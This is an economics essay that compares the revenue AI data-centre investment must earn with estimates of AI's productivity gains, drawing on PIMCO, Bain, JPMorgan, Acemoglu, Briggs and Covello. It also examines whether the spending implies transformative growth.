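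*The Economics of AI Scale*, by the bond investor PIMCO, estimates how many people $200 billion of servers could serve. At $350,000 each, that buys about 570,000 servers. If each can process 2,000 tokens a second and works half the time, together they process almost 50 trillion tokens a day. PIMCO calculates that this is enough for 4.9 billion people with typical consumer habits, which implies about 10,000 tokens a day each. Slightly different assumptions give anything from 2 billion to 8 billion people. At $20 a month, 4.9 billion users would pay $1.2 trillion a year.

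On the common basis of $53 of revenue per $100 of assets, $200 billion of servers needs to earn about $106 billion a year, or $1.80 a month from each of the 4.9 billion users. PIMCO's figure of $1.2 trillion a year is what the servers would earn if all those users, more than half the world's population, paid the price of a chatbot subscription.

PIMCO recognises that software agents, rather than people, may use much of the capacity. If each office worker's agents used a million tokens a day, the same servers could support only 49 million such workers, and revenue from each would have to be about $180 a month, or a little over $2,100 a year.

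That is a lot for a subscription but not for business software. Large firms already spend roughly $1,000–3,500 per employee on software each year, according to 2023 data cited by J.P. Morgan Asset Management. At $3,500 per employee, it would take 186 million workers to generate $650 billion a year, more than the number of people on US payrolls. At $30 a month, a more typical price for an add-on to office software, it would take 1.8 billion. Companies around the world would have to raise their software budgets by almost half for per-user subscriptions alone to bring in $650 billion of new revenue. Alternatively, they could pay AI suppliers for work done instead of for access.

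### Tasks and wages

Suppose customers pay AI companies $5 for each completed task that would take a person half an hour. The same task costs an employer about $16 at the average American wage of about $33 an hour. Revenue of $650 billion would then require 130 billion tasks a year, or about three per working day for every American worker. Revenue of $2 trillion would require ten a day, which would take a person about five hours. Revenue of $6 trillion would require 29 a day, or nearly 15 hours of work, so customers abroad would have to buy most of them, or AI would have to do work that nobody does today.

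The AI company in this example collects about 30% of what its customer saves. This is the capture share, the fraction of the value AI creates for customers that AI suppliers collect as revenue. If competition halves the price to $2.50, the capture share falls and the customer is better off, but the industry has to sell twice as many tasks to earn the same revenue.

PIMCO also calculates that if its $1.2 trillion came entirely from labour savings, labour's share of US national income would have to fall by four percentage points. The share fell by five points between 2000 and 2010, during the "China shock", when American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad. PIMCO concludes that investors must be counting on AI to create new products as well as to cut costs.

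The comparison has two flaws with opposite effects. PIMCO counts 4.9 billion users around the world but takes their payments out of American incomes, which greatly overstates the effect on American workers. It also assumes that AI suppliers collect every dollar their customers save, which understates the effect. If suppliers collected 30% of the savings, customers would have to save $4 trillion on labour, or 13% of US income, to pay them $1.2 trillion. Labour's share of income needn't fall by 13 points, because competition would force companies to pass some of the savings on through lower prices.

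For $6 trillion, the same method gives 18 points if Americans pay for everything and about five if they pay in proportion to their share of world output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labour's share of income falls by 15 points in that scenario, from 60% to 45%. Bain's figure could therefore mean a disruption on the scale of the China shock or one worse than the extreme scenario, depending on how much of the total Americans pay.

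### The claim about 250 million jobs

In October 2026 several websites reported that AI companies would have to replace 250 million jobs to earn back their spending. The number seems to come from *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026), published on 26 September. Marin Ivezic estimated that AI firms need $2.5 trillion a year to justify current spending. He gave a range of 25 million to 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value the firms keep.

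Dividing $2.5 trillion by 25 million jobs gives $100,000 a job, and dividing it by 250 million gives $10,000. The 25 million figure is based on the assumption that AI suppliers collect the full cost of a $100,000 worker, and the 250 million figure on the assumption that they collect a tenth of it.

Others repeated the claim without the range. A TechRadar article, *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026), presented replacing 250 million jobs as the only solution. A day later, *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) equated the $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs paying $100,000 each. Those jobs would pay $25 trillion, more than twice the American wage bill, so leaving out the capture share makes the claim wrong by a factor of ten.

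Revenue converts to jobs by the formula jobs replaced = revenue / (cost of a job × capture share). The next table applies it to $2.5 trillion of revenue and lists jobs replaced in millions.

| Yearly cost of a job | 10% captured | 30% captured | 100% captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1,250 | 417 | 125 |
| $67,920 (average US wage) | 368 | 123 | 37 |
| $100,000 | 250 | 83 | 25 |

The $100,000 per job is well above the average wage, but it is a reasonable estimate for an American job because an employer who cuts one also saves on benefits, payroll taxes and office space. It is far too high for most of the world. Ivezic and Blake compare the 250 million jobs with the 159 million on American payrolls, but AI companies sell worldwide. Spreading the losses over more countries makes them a smaller share of each workforce but raises the total number, because AI companies earn less from replacing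 a job that costs $20,000.

Collins also applied the 250 million jobs to past spending, writing that AI infrastructure has cost $1.5 trillion so far and that earning this back might require that many jobs. On the common basis, $1.5 trillion of assets needs about $790 billion a year, less than a third of $2.5 trillion. Blake's description fits the $2.5 trillion better because he ties it to sustaining the current pace of construction, and spending $1 trillion a year indefinitely would require about $2.6 trillion a year. The same replaced jobs could meet this requirement every year, so it doesn't imply 250 million new job losses annually.

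The larger problem is the assumption that all the revenue comes from replacing workers. At $10,000 of revenue per job, the industry's current run-rate of $290 billion would mean that AI had already replaced 29 million jobs. Even if only half of these were American, 9% of US payroll jobs would be gone. Yet Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market in July 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Employers may cut jobs some time after they start paying for AI, so effects could still appear. But a loss of 14 million jobs would be hard to miss, so most of today's revenue must come from other uses, such as helping employees get more done or entertaining consumers.

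Forecasts of job losses can also be converted into estimates of AI revenue. Boston Consulting Group estimates that 10–15% of US jobs, or 16–24 million, are vulnerable to elimination, according to *Modeling Ghost GDP*. At $100,000 per job, with AI suppliers capturing 30%, replacing them would bring suppliers $475–710 billion a year. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, whose working paper ProMarket describes, predict the loss of about 20 million American jobs and long-run output gains of roughly $2 trillion. A 30% share of those gains would be $600 billion. Both estimates are close to JPMorgan's $650 billion but far below Bain's $2 trillion or $6 trillion. Most of Bain's revenue would have to come from other countries and from uses of AI that don't eliminate jobs.

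### How much of the value suppliers keep

If suppliers capture 30% of the value they create, $6 trillion of revenue means $20 trillion of value a year. That is 13% of the $158 trillion of world output that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) forecasts for 2031, the year of Bain's estimate. The table uses that forecast throughout. The $20 trillion is often compared with 2025 output of $118 trillion instead, which gives 17% but mixes two different years.

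| Capture share | Value needed for $650bn | Value needed for $2tn | Value needed for $6tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.5tn (4% of world output) | $20tn (13%) | $60tn (38%) |
| 30% | $2.2tn (1.4%) | $6.7tn (4%) | $20tn (13%) |
| 50% | $1.3tn (0.8%) | $4tn (2.5%) | $12tn (8%) |

The capture share matters as much as the revenue estimate. Revenue of $2 trillion at a 10% share requires $20 trillion of value, the same as revenue of $6 trillion at a 30% share.

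Nobody has measured the share for AI, but the best-known evidence from earlier technologies seems at first to suggest a figure far below 30%. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. Dividing $6 trillion by 2.2% gives $273 trillion, more than twice the world's output in 2026.

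That division is a mistake because Nordhaus measured profits above a normal return, while required revenue also covers costs. Suppose customers pay $100 for an AI service that is worth $330 to them. The supplier spends $95 on running costs and a normal return to its investors, which leaves $5 of extra profit. The supplier's revenue is 30% of the service's value to customers. The net gain from the service is $235 ($330 minus the $95 it cost to provide), and the extra profit is 2.1% of that, very close to Nordhaus's figure.

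So Nordhaus's result is compatible with a capture share of 30%. It doesn't make the required revenue harder to earn, because in the general formula investors earn only the return they require. It is a bigger problem for shareholders who hope to earn far more than that.

Business software is a more direct comparison because its revenue is known. Large firms spend $1,000–3,500 per employee on software, which is 1.5–5% of the average American wage. If software makes an employee 10% more productive, software companies collect 15–50% of the value. A 30% share for AI would fall within that range, but the range depends on the 10% figure, which is a guess.

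AI's share could well be lower, because customers won't pay more than the price of the cheapest model that can do the job, however much the work is worth. Anthropic's recent price cuts suggest that this price competition has started. A developer with a clearly better model can charge more only until its rivals catch up.

Even a high capture share wouldn't reconcile Bain's figure with some estimates of AI's value. IDC's *The $22.5 Trillion AI Opportunity* (2026) puts the total at $22.5 trillion for 2025 to 2031, an average of $3.2 trillion a year. For suppliers to earn $6 trillion a year by capturing 30% of the value, AI would have to create $20 trillion a year, nearly IDC's total for all seven years. The value created in 2031 would presumably be above average, but even if it were $8 trillion, suppliers would need to capture 75% of it.

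### New money and moved money

AI can be valuable to the businesses that buy it without adding to total output. Suppose a retailer pays an outsourcing company $1 million a year to answer shoppers' questions, then replaces it with an AI service that costs $600,000 a year. AI revenue rises by $600,000 and the retailer saves $400,000, but shoppers get the same answers as before. Total output rises only when the outsourcing company's former employees produce something else. If a drug company instead spends $600,000 on AI and discovers a medicine it would otherwise have missed, AI revenue rises by the same amount, but output rises straight away.

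For investors in a data centre, money that customers move from their outsourcing budgets is worth as much as new spending. The exception is revenue that replaces sales of the investors' own products. If Google's AI answers earn $10 billion from advertisers who would otherwise have bought $10 billion of ordinary search adverts, Google has more servers to pay for and no more revenue, though it may have kept those advertisers from leaving for a rival.

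The venture capitalist Tunguz, in *The 4 Trillion Dollar AI Data Center Debt Wave*, puts the enterprise software market at about $1.4 trillion today and worldwide spending on information technology at $9 trillion in 2030. JPMorgan's $650 billion would be 46% of today's software market. Bain's $2 trillion would exceed that market but would be only 22% of the 2030 technology spending. Bain's $6 trillion would be two-thirds of it, which isn't realistic. This is partly because the $9 trillion probably already includes a lot of AI spending, such as the data centres that the revenue is supposed to pay for.

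AI revenue alone can't show how much AI has changed the economy. The industry could reach $650 billion with little growth in output, mostly by taking over money that companies already spend on software, adverts and outsourcing. To reach $6 trillion, it would have to draw heavily on wages or on products that don't exist yet. Similarly, in Bain's *AI Will Shift $4.7 Trillion in Profits. What's Your Stake?*, Toner (2026) expects companies to create some profits and to win or lose others, so the $4.7 trillion isn't a measure of growth.

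There is little evidence on how much of firms' AI spending is new money. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reported in January 2026 that about 60% of firms expect to expand their AI budgets significantly. J.P. Morgan considers it an open question whether firms will add this money or take it from the rest of their technology budgets.

### Implied and measured adoption

In the same article, J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated that 55% of American adults used generative AI weekly and 17% of American firms had adopted it. If all of those adults, about 150 million people, paid $20 a month, the revenue would be $36 billion a year, about 5.5% of JPMorgan's $650 billion. The number of users can't double because more than half of adults already use generative AI, so American consumers can't make up the rest at anything like current subscription prices.

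AI revenue has more room to grow among businesses. The 17% is a share of firms, so a shop with five employees may count as much as a bank with 50,000, and the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher. Suppose it is 40%, or 63 million people. If their employers spent $3,500 a year on AI for each of them, as much as the heaviest buyers spend per worker on all their software, the total would be $222 billion. If employers spent that much on every American worker, the total would be $554 billion, still less than $650 billion.

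AI revenue has already reached almost half of what JPMorgan's estimate requires, and it has grown much faster than the number of users could have. It will be about four times as high in 2026 as in 2025, while 55% of American adults already used AI weekly by the start of the year, so that share could not double.

Most of the growth must therefore have come from customers each spending more, which doesn't show up in surveys that ask whether people use AI. Anthropic's existing customers, for example, had increased their spending about ninefold. To reach $2 trillion, the industry's run-rate would have to grow to almost seven times its autumn 2026 level. Even if the number of paying customers doubled, the average customer would have to spend about three and a half times as much.

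Whether businesses will pay that much depends on what they get back. In Bain's survey from April 2026, among companies that had measured their savings from AI, the largest group had cut costs by 10% or less. A company that saves 10% on a $67,920 employee gains about $6,800 a year. It could happily pay $2,000 of that for the AI, a capture share of about 30%. It would not pay $12,600, the amount per American worker that corresponds to $2 trillion, and it would not pay even the $4,100 for long if it also had to cover training and supervision. At $2,000 per worker, reaching $2 trillion would take a billion workers who cost as much as this employee, and few countries outside the rich world have workers that expensive. AI companies would have to save their customers considerably more than 10%, or sell them something other than savings.

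## Goldman Sachs's sceptics and the estimates of AI's benefits

Some economists estimate AI's economic benefits directly rather than starting from spending on data centres. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise American output by about 0.9% within ten years, while Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects 6.1%. In a US economy of about $32 trillion, those gains are worth roughly $290 billion and $1.95 trillion a year. Customers could probably afford the $2 trillion of worldwide revenue in Bain's 2025 estimate if Briggs is right, but if Acemoglu is right, AI companies already collect nearly as much revenue as the benefits can support.

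### The 2024 debate

Both men set out their estimates in Goldman Sachs's *Gen AI* (2024), a collection of interviews and articles on whether about $1 trillion of planned AI spending would pay off.

Jim Covello, Goldman's head of equity research, doubted that AI would be worth what companies were spending on it. He asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. The internet was cheap from the start, and Amazon could undersell bookshops because it had no shops to run. By contrast, he argued, AI companies were replacing low-wage work with extremely expensive machines. His department had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost, and AI often failed at basic summaries. To justify its cost, AI would have to solve complex problems, and Covello thought its developers had not designed it to do that.

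He didn't expect falling costs to make the investment worthwhile either. Chips got cheaper for decades because competitors such as AMD forced Intel to cut prices, but Nvidia had no comparable competitor in AI chips. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, had raised its prices from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions in some cases.

Covello's $1 trillion is a one-off cost, so AI doesn't have to solve a problem worth $1 trillion every year. On the common basis of $53 of revenue per $100 of assets, AI would need to earn about $530 billion a year. That figure is probably too high, because his total includes power infrastructure, which lasts much longer than five years.

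Goldman's software analyst, Kash Rangan, and its internet analyst, Eric Sheridan, were more hopeful. Rangan argued that every computing boom produces infrastructure first, then platforms, then applications, so the lack of a "killer application" in 2024 was normal. He also expected costs to fall. In 1997 a server from Sun Microsystems cost $64,000, and within three years companies could match it for a fiftieth of the price. Covello replied that AI needs far more chips than the internet had needed Sun servers.

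Sheridan pointed out that cloud companies were spending just over 30% of their cloud revenue on capex, much as in earlier technology cycles. That argument is weaker now, since the ratio at Amazon's cloud division passed 75% in 2025. Rangan was reassured that rich, established companies were leading the spending, unlike in the late 1990s. Those companies are still rich, but they now borrow heavily to pay for it.

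Covello was the only sceptic among the four Goldman analysts who debated the payoff, but the headline of 404 Media's *Goldman Sachs* attributed to the whole bank the view that AI was overhyped, expensive and unreliable.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings in individual parts of the economy add up. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 14% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.14% fewer resources. The total gain is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks.

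He fills in the formula as follows:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of an affected task by 27%.
4. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%, and many people still cite "0.7%".

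Acemoglu then lowers his estimate from 0.66% to 0.53%, because the experiments behind the 27% figure tested easy tasks. He expects smaller savings on work that depends on context and has no clear right answer.

GDP rises by more than productivity because companies respond by investing more. In a standard growth model, the long-run GDP gain equals the productivity gain divided by labour's share of national income. If that share is 60%, a productivity gain of 0.53% raises GDP by about 0.9%.

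The 23% is the weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. A company often has to train a vision system for one job but can use the same language model for thousands, so the profitable share is probably higher for language models.

Acemoglu's choice of experiments matters less. He averaged two studies and left out a third, in which programmers saved 56%, because he thought its task was too simple. Including it would raise the average saving to about 36% and the productivity gain from 0.66% to only 0.88%.

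### Why Briggs's estimate is so much larger

Briggs assumes that AI will eventually automate 25% of all tasks and raise productivity by 9.2%. He also worked out which assumptions separate him from Acemoglu:

| Assumption | Effect on productivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.5 |
| More tasks exposed to AI | +0.3 |
| Includes exposed tasks that Acemoglu thinks will not be profitable to automate | +4.3 |
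| Larger cost savings | +0.9 |
| More output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 |
| Displaced workers find new jobs, and AI creates new tasks | +2.4 |
| Briggs's estimate | 9.2 |

Half of the gap comes from the 23%. Briggs agreed in 2024 that many tasks were not yet worth automating and might not be within ten years. But he expected costs to fall in the longer run, as they have for most technologies.

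New jobs and tasks account for more than a quarter of the gap. Briggs cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of American workers work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu replies that this is "not a law of nature" and depends on which technologies people choose to build.

Comparing Briggs's 9.2% with Acemoglu's 0.53% exaggerates their disagreement about the next ten years. By the growth-model rule, a 9.2% productivity gain raises GDP by about 15%, which is Briggs's estimate once companies have fully adopted AI. He expects a GDP gain of only 6.1% by 2034, because adoption started slowly. His forecast included no boost from AI before 2027, according to Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*. Over the same ten years, his GDP estimate is about seven times Acemoglu's.

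Other economists have used nearly the same formula with different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets several of them side by side:

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share profitable to automate | Saving per task | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
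| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their 80% means that the cost of a task falls by about 55%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a gain from AI ten times as large as Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. The formula multiplies the inputs together, so an economist who is somewhat more optimistic about each one forecasts a much larger gain.

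### Comparing the benefits with the required revenue

Acemoglu's and Briggs's estimates cover only the United States, while the required revenues are worldwide. The table assumes that Americans pay a quarter of the total, in line with their share of world output.

| Required revenue, worldwide | American quarter ($bn a year) | Share of Acemoglu's $290bn | Share of Briggs's $1,950bn |
|---|---|---|---|
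| $650bn (JPMorgan) | 163 | 56% | 8% |
| $2tn (Bain, 2025) | 500 | 172% | 26% |
| $2.7tn (JPMorgan, recalculated) | 673 | 232% | 34% |
| $6tn (Bain, 2026) | 1,500 | 517% | 77% |

If AI suppliers capture 30% of the benefits, Acemoglu's estimate implies that they could earn about $87 billion a year in America, or $350 billion worldwide, which is only about 20% more than the industry's run-rate in autumn 2026. Briggs's estimate implies about $2.3 trillion worldwide, or eight times the run-rate. Acemoglu's worldwide figure is about four times his American one, but Americans probably pay more than a quarter of today's AI revenue. If they pay half, the industry's American revenue already exceeds $87 billion a year.

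A share above 100% is possible. The retailer that replaced its outsourcing company with AI paid $600,000 and saved $400,000, so it paid 150% of the saving. But for the share to exceed 100% across the economy, companies would mostly have to pay for AI with money they already spend on other suppliers, and American companies could not plausibly move $1.5 trillion a year.

Timing makes the comparison less favourable for Briggs too. Servers bought in 2026 have to earn back their cost by about 2031, but his 6.1% gain is for 2034. If the gain builds up evenly from the start of 2027, only half of it will be in place by the end of 2030. The percentages in his column would then double for revenue due that year.

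### What has changed since 2024

Covello's description of the technology is out of date. In 2024 AI struggled with basic summaries, but it now does long software projects, and Covello himself has praised its progress. The cost of a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a job that cost six times as much with AI as with a person would cost the same with either after about 20 months, if suppliers passed on the savings.

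He was more accurate about the price of the equipment. Nvidia has kept its pricing power, memory has become much more expensive, and customers often spend what they save per task on harder tasks and larger models. The $1 trillion figure that seemed enormous in 2024 was too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone will have spent about $1.55 trillion on capex between 2023 and the end of 2026.

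Cheaper and better models should raise the share of tasks that companies can profitably automate. The table shows the results of Acemoglu's formula for different values of that share and of the labour saving, without his adjustment for hard tasks.

| Exposed tasks worth automating | Labour saving | Productivity gain | GDP gain | $bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 1.1% | 350 |
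| 50% | 27% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 770 |
| 100% | 27% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 1,530 |
| 100% | 36% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 2,040 |

If AI became cheap enough to use for every exposed task and saved the 36% found across all three experiments, Acemoglu's own formula would give a larger GDP gain than Briggs expects by 2034, even without new tasks or products. The 19.9% estimate of what AI could affect is also old, and should be higher for models that can work alone for hours. Companies may still take more than ten years to reorganise their work around AI, and Acemoglu gives this more weight than the price of the models.

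Daron Acemoglu has barely changed his estimates of AI's benefits. In June 2026 he still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% from automating 5% of tasks, and a GDP gain of 1–1.5%, or $320–480 billion a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He thinks that large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. By October he agreed that current models have "impressive capabilities" but called the result distorted intelligence, according to Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

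But the meaning of the 5% seems to have shifted. In 2024 it included tasks in which AI only helps a worker. In his essay *Will AI Replace Workers?* (2026), Acemoglu expects that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely within ten years. Complete replacement should save far more than 27% of the labour cost. If it saved 80%, automating 4.6% of tasks would raise productivity by about 2%, three times his original result, and the tasks in which AI helps a worker would add to that.

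The essay compares AI to speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers got little from the technology for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, poor targeting and compatibility problems. Chatbots have not had that delay. About 53% of people adopted generative AI within three years, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had, according to Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026). The comparison fits companies better, because they have adopted AI more slowly.

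Acemoglu's formula also leaves out faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this excludes AI's most important effects, and that more computing-intensive research alone could double productivity growth. Doubling a growth rate of about 1.4% a year would leave output around 15% higher after a decade. Acemoglu accepted in 2024 that AI could transform science, but expected few if any such changes within ten years. His forecast now looks too cautious about what AI can do. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research, and cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Discoveries could still take many years to become products that raise GDP.

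### Covello two years later

In Goldman Sachs's *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast recorded in May, Covello began by saying what he had got wrong. Consumers had adopted AI much faster than he expected, and the technology had made "incredible progress". He had also predicted that hyperscalers would cut their capex if their shares did badly for long enough. The shares lagged the market, but the companies raised capex.

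Covello is still at least as sceptical about the economics as he was in 2024. Businesses have spent more without earning it back, so the eventual payoff has to be larger. Chip makers have taken almost all the profit. Covello covered chip companies for 16 years, and in every earlier cycle they did well when their customers did well. He argues that they are now prospering at their customers' expense. Either those customers will start making money or they will eventually buy fewer chips. In both cases he expects hyperscalers' shares to do better than chip makers', which reverses his advice from 2024.

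His evidence is stronger for OpenAI, whose losses are about as large as its revenue, than for the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers whose capex is growing fast can run short of cash even while they earn good returns, and Sheridan's team, which produced Goldman's $1.42 trillion estimate, thinks they are earning good returns.

George Lee, who co-heads the Goldman Sachs Global Institute and is more optimistic than Covello, agrees that the payoff has to be very large. He expects total spending of $7–8 trillion and thinks that taking over existing profits in industries such as advertising would not be enough to justify it. On the common basis, assets worth that much would need $3.7–4.2 trillion of revenue a year if they were all in use at once, which is about half of what Briggs's 6.1% gain would be worth if applied to the whole world. Lee expects entirely new economic activity to fill the gap, as it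 did after the industrial and computer revolutions. He notes that AI model companies took three years to reach a level of revenue that cloud companies took 15 to 17 years to reach.

The May 2026 Goldman article that gives the adoption figures also sets out Covello's advice to business customers. He thinks disorganised data holds them back more than model quality does. For example, an AI agent can't recommend the right product if the retailer keeps its stock records and customer profiles in separate systems. He also recommends sending simple requests to small, cheap models and saving the expensive ones for work where mistakes are costly. This would improve customers' returns, but partly by reducing what they pay AI suppliers. Unless cheaper AI leads customers to use much more of it, there would be less revenue to pay for the data centres.

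### Do business customers make money from AI?

Covello thinks the whole debate depends on whether companies earn a return on AI. Much of the evidence that they don't is weaker than it sounds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*, reports MIT research in which 95% of organisations had earned no return on their AI pilots. But pilots are small trials, which companies run partly to find out what doesn't work. He also cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY, in which 99% of companies reported losses from AI-related risks, averaging $4.4 million each. The survey didn't measure net returns, so a company that lost $4.4 million to AI mistakes could still have saved $50 million by using AI.

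The consultancy Cognizant estimates that AI is already disrupting 93% of jobs, six years earlier than it had projected, but that the expected productivity gains have not followed. Covello says surveys consistently find that ordinary workers get less benefit from AI than their executives expected. Bain's finding that many companies had saved 10% or less also suggests that the benefits have been smaller than expected, although savings of 10% are well above zero.

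Controlled studies show larger productivity gains than company accounts do. Briggs put the average gain in early studies of adopters at about 25%. Acemoglu objects that researchers mostly test well-defined tasks, which are a small part of what most employees do. Lee has seen extraordinary gains at start-ups that designed their whole business around AI, but large companies have to fit it into old systems and habits. So the large gains in experiments and the small gains in company accounts could both be accurate.

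National statistics don't settle the matter. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the ten-year average, and credits AI with much of the improvement. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. The growth above that average is worth nearly $400 billion a year. Customers worldwide spent about $50 billion on AI in 2025. If Americans paid half of that and AI caused all the extra growth, each dollar they spent would have added about $15 to output, which seems far too much for a technology that most firms barely used. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on national productivity so far, and attribute the recent improvement mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

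Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold, which suggests that many of them find AI worth paying for. The increase is hard to explain if nearly all of them were getting nothing from AI, though fear of falling behind could explain part of it, as Covello believes.

But rising spending on AI doesn't have to raise profits. Suppose two competing insurers each use AI to cut their costs by 5%, and competition forces both to lower their prices by the same amount. Neither makes more money, and their policyholders get all the benefit. Yet neither can stop paying for AI without losing business to the other. Lee describes this trap and thinks it keeps companies spending. This is good for the owners of data centres, because customers could keep paying for AI for years without ever reporting a return on it.

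## Does the spending imply an expectation of transformative AI?

AI companies' spending shows that they expect a very large market or fear missing one, but not that they expect AI to transform the economy. Even Bain's $6 trillion of revenue a year would add only about three percentage points to annual world growth, while a common threshold for transformative growth is 30% a year. A company could also expect to break even from ordinary sales alone, or from ordinary sales plus a small chance of a much larger payoff.

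### How much growth the revenue implies

If Bain's $6 trillion is 30% of the value AI creates, that value is $20 trillion, or 17% of world output in 2025. Adding it over five years would raise annual growth by 3.2 percentage points, roughly doubling the normal rate of about 3%. This would be a very large change, but *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses the term "explosive growth" only for rates above 30%.

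The table does the same sum for other estimates. The third row is JPMorgan's estimate on the common basis.

| Required revenue per year | Extra growth if suppliers capture 30% (points a year) | Extra growth if suppliers capture 10% (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $650bn (JPMorgan) | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| $2tn (Bain, 2025) | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| $2.7tn (JPMorgan, recalculated) | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| $6tn (Bain, 2026) | 3.2 | 8.6 |

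These figures are probably too high, because they treat all of AI's value as new output. Dividing the $20 trillion by the IMF's forecast for 2031 output, instead of by 2025 output, also lowers the 3.2 points to 2.4.

We can also work back from the threshold to the revenue. Growth of 30% a year for five years would multiply world output by 3.7, from $128 trillion in 2026 to about $475 trillion in 2031. The IMF forecasts $158 trillion for that year. If AI produced the whole difference and its suppliers captured 30% of it, they would earn about $95 trillion a year, or 16 times Bain's figure. At Bain's ratio of capex to revenue, an industry with that revenue would invest about $24 trillion a year.

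Neither of the two best-known figures requires anything close to transformative AI. Cahn's $600 billion, spread over five years, is $120 billion a year, less than customers will spend on AI in 2026. JPMorgan's $650 billion a year is less than half of today's market for business software. Software companies built that market while the world economy grew at its usual pace, so an industry half its size wouldn't need a transformed economy either.

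A threshold of 30% is very demanding, though. Growth was far slower during the industrial revolution, the usual yardstick for transformative AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the rise in British output per person between 1760 and 1840 at 70%, or less than 0.7% a year. Even in Japan, where output per person grew tenfold between 1945 and 1970, growth averaged less than 10% a year.

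A gain of 3.2 points a year is fast by the British standard, but it adds up to only 17% over five years and would have to continue for about 17 years to match the 70%. Whether Bain's $6 trillion would count as transformative therefore depends on what happens after 2031, when most of the servers bought in 2026 will be out of service.

### What the investment data imply

Wachter and Wachter estimate what managers must believe for the spending to make sense. They assume a company invests until its last dollar just earns the required return, which they set at 15%. In their model, the best amount of AI capital rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity, so a sudden jump in capital shows how large a productivity jump managers think has happened.

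The calculation has three steps:

1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that is enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion.
2. The five companies will invest about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, including an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027.
3. More than half of that replaces worn-out equipment. The rest raises the stock to about 2.7 times its original size.

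The managers are acting as if the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive. But the sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom. In the model, its share rises to 8%, and by 2030 GDP is 5.4% higher than it would otherwise have been. That adds 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, much more than Acemoglu expects from AI but far below 30%.

The paper's abstract gives a much wider range, from 5% to 58%. The higher numbers come from adding one or two more productivity jumps, each as large as the first.

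| Further jumps by 2030 | GDP gain by 2030 | AI investment afterwards ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 441 |
| One | 20% | 1,186 |
| Two | 58% | 3,192 |

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, so only the 5% figure comes from the investment data.

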